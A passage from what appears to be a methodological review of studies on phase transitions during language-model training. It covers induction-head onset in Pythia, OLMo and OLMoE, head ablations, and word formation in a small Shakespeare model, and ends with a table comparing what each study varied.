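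This matters for the comparison with Pythia, whose strongest head was well above the threshold by update 1,000. If OLMo's first head had also passed the threshold by its update 1,000 (2 billion tokens), the first induction heads in the two models could have formed at the same point. If it passed at 10 billion tokens, OLMo was later. The three-head milestone therefore makes OLMo's delay look more certain than it is.

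Another of Xu's measures gives a different onset within Pythia itself. The participation ratio estimates how many independent directions a head's outputs occupy across 2,000 test sequences:

participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the outputs' total squared size in direction i. It is 1 if all outputs lie along one line and k if they spread evenly over k directions. For the head that was strongest at the end of training, the ratio rose from 2.6 at update 64 to 27 at update 256, but its attention to the correct token crossed the threshold only at the update-3,000 checkpoint.

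Xu presents this as a twelvefold lead, but that comparison omits the checkpoints between updates 512 and 3,000, so the true lead could be little more than twofold. The ratio is also a sign of specialization in general, and syntactic attention appears at about update 256 in the smaller Pythia models, so the early rise may have nothing to do with copying.

### Heads that lose their role

Induction heads can also disappear. In each of the three models, the heads that first passed the threshold and those that passed it at the end shared only about a third of their combined members. Tracing a finished model's best head back through the checkpoints may therefore show when that head changed role but miss the earlier onset of copying. For example, one of OLMo's final induction heads started with no preference for the correct token and passed the threshold only late in training. Taking the best head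 at each checkpoint, as Aoyama and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

Xu tested what the departing heads contributed by switching them off and measuring accuracy on a copying task. In Pythia, removing three of them soon after they formed lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points. By the end of training, all three had become attention sinks, and removing them did not lower accuracy.

In OLMoE, one former induction head had switched to attending from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. It no longer counted as an induction head, but removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3 points. Copying involves finding the earlier occurrence, so the threshold on attention to the following token misses some heads that contribute to copying. This is another reason why an onset based on the number of induction heads can differ from one based on copying accuracy.

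### Five seeds in one configuration

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a transition at a more basic level, the formation of words. The researchers trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, in sequences of 128 characters. At each checkpoint, they generated text and separated the words that occur in the training text from those that don't.

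Between updates 230 and 250, the average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to about 2.5. The variety of incorrect words peaked at around the same time and then fell sharply, while the loss curves stayed smooth. The pattern appeared with five random seeds.

Some of the evidence for a sudden reorganization is weaker than it looks. The researchers split the generated text into 21-word windows, counted the correct words in each, and calculated the index of dispersion, which is the variance of these counts divided by their mean. The index is 1 for a Poisson distribution, the usual model of rare independent events. The index for correct words started near 1 and fell, while the index for incorrect words rose towards 1. The researchers interpret these opposite changes as a sign of hidden order.

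Yet words that are correct or incorrect purely at random would behave the same way. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). The index is then

1 − p for correct words, and p for incorrect words

The values are 0.9 and 0.1 when 10% of words are correct, and 0.1 and 0.9 when 90% are. They can therefore swap just because the model gets more words right, and the index adds little to the changes in word length and vocabulary.

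The timing is repeatable across five seeds in this configuration. All five runs used the same batch size, context size and model size, so they don't establish whether the transition would stay at the same number of tokens, updates or FLOPs if these changed.

Even the unit is uncertain, because the paper uses "steps" and "epochs" interchangeably. An epoch is one full pass through the training text. The model had processed about 264 million characters if the transition came after 240 epochs, but about 2 million if it came after 240 updates with a batch of, say, 64 sequences. The paper does not give the batch size, so readers can't convert updates into epochs.

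### What each study varied

The table includes the two main batch-size experiments on copying for comparison. Its last column shows whether the reported results can separate tokens from updates.

| Transition | Study | Reported in | What varied | Separates tokens from updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Aoyama and colleagues | Updates and tokens | Batch, context and model size | Yes |
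| Six-token copying | Lv and colleagues | Updates and tokens | Batch size | Yes, within a narrow range |
| Syntactic attention in GPT-2-style models and Pythia | Aoyama and Wilcox | Tokens | Batch size, model family | Partly, because other settings also differ |
| Syntactic attention in BERT | Chen and colleagues | Updates | Random seed, penalty on the structure | No |
| N-gram phases | Michaelov and colleagues | Order of phases | Architecture, text, model size | Not from the order alone |
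| Induction heads and attention sinks in three models | Xu | Tokens | Architecture, text | No |
| Word formation | *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* | "Steps" and "epochs" | Random seed | No |
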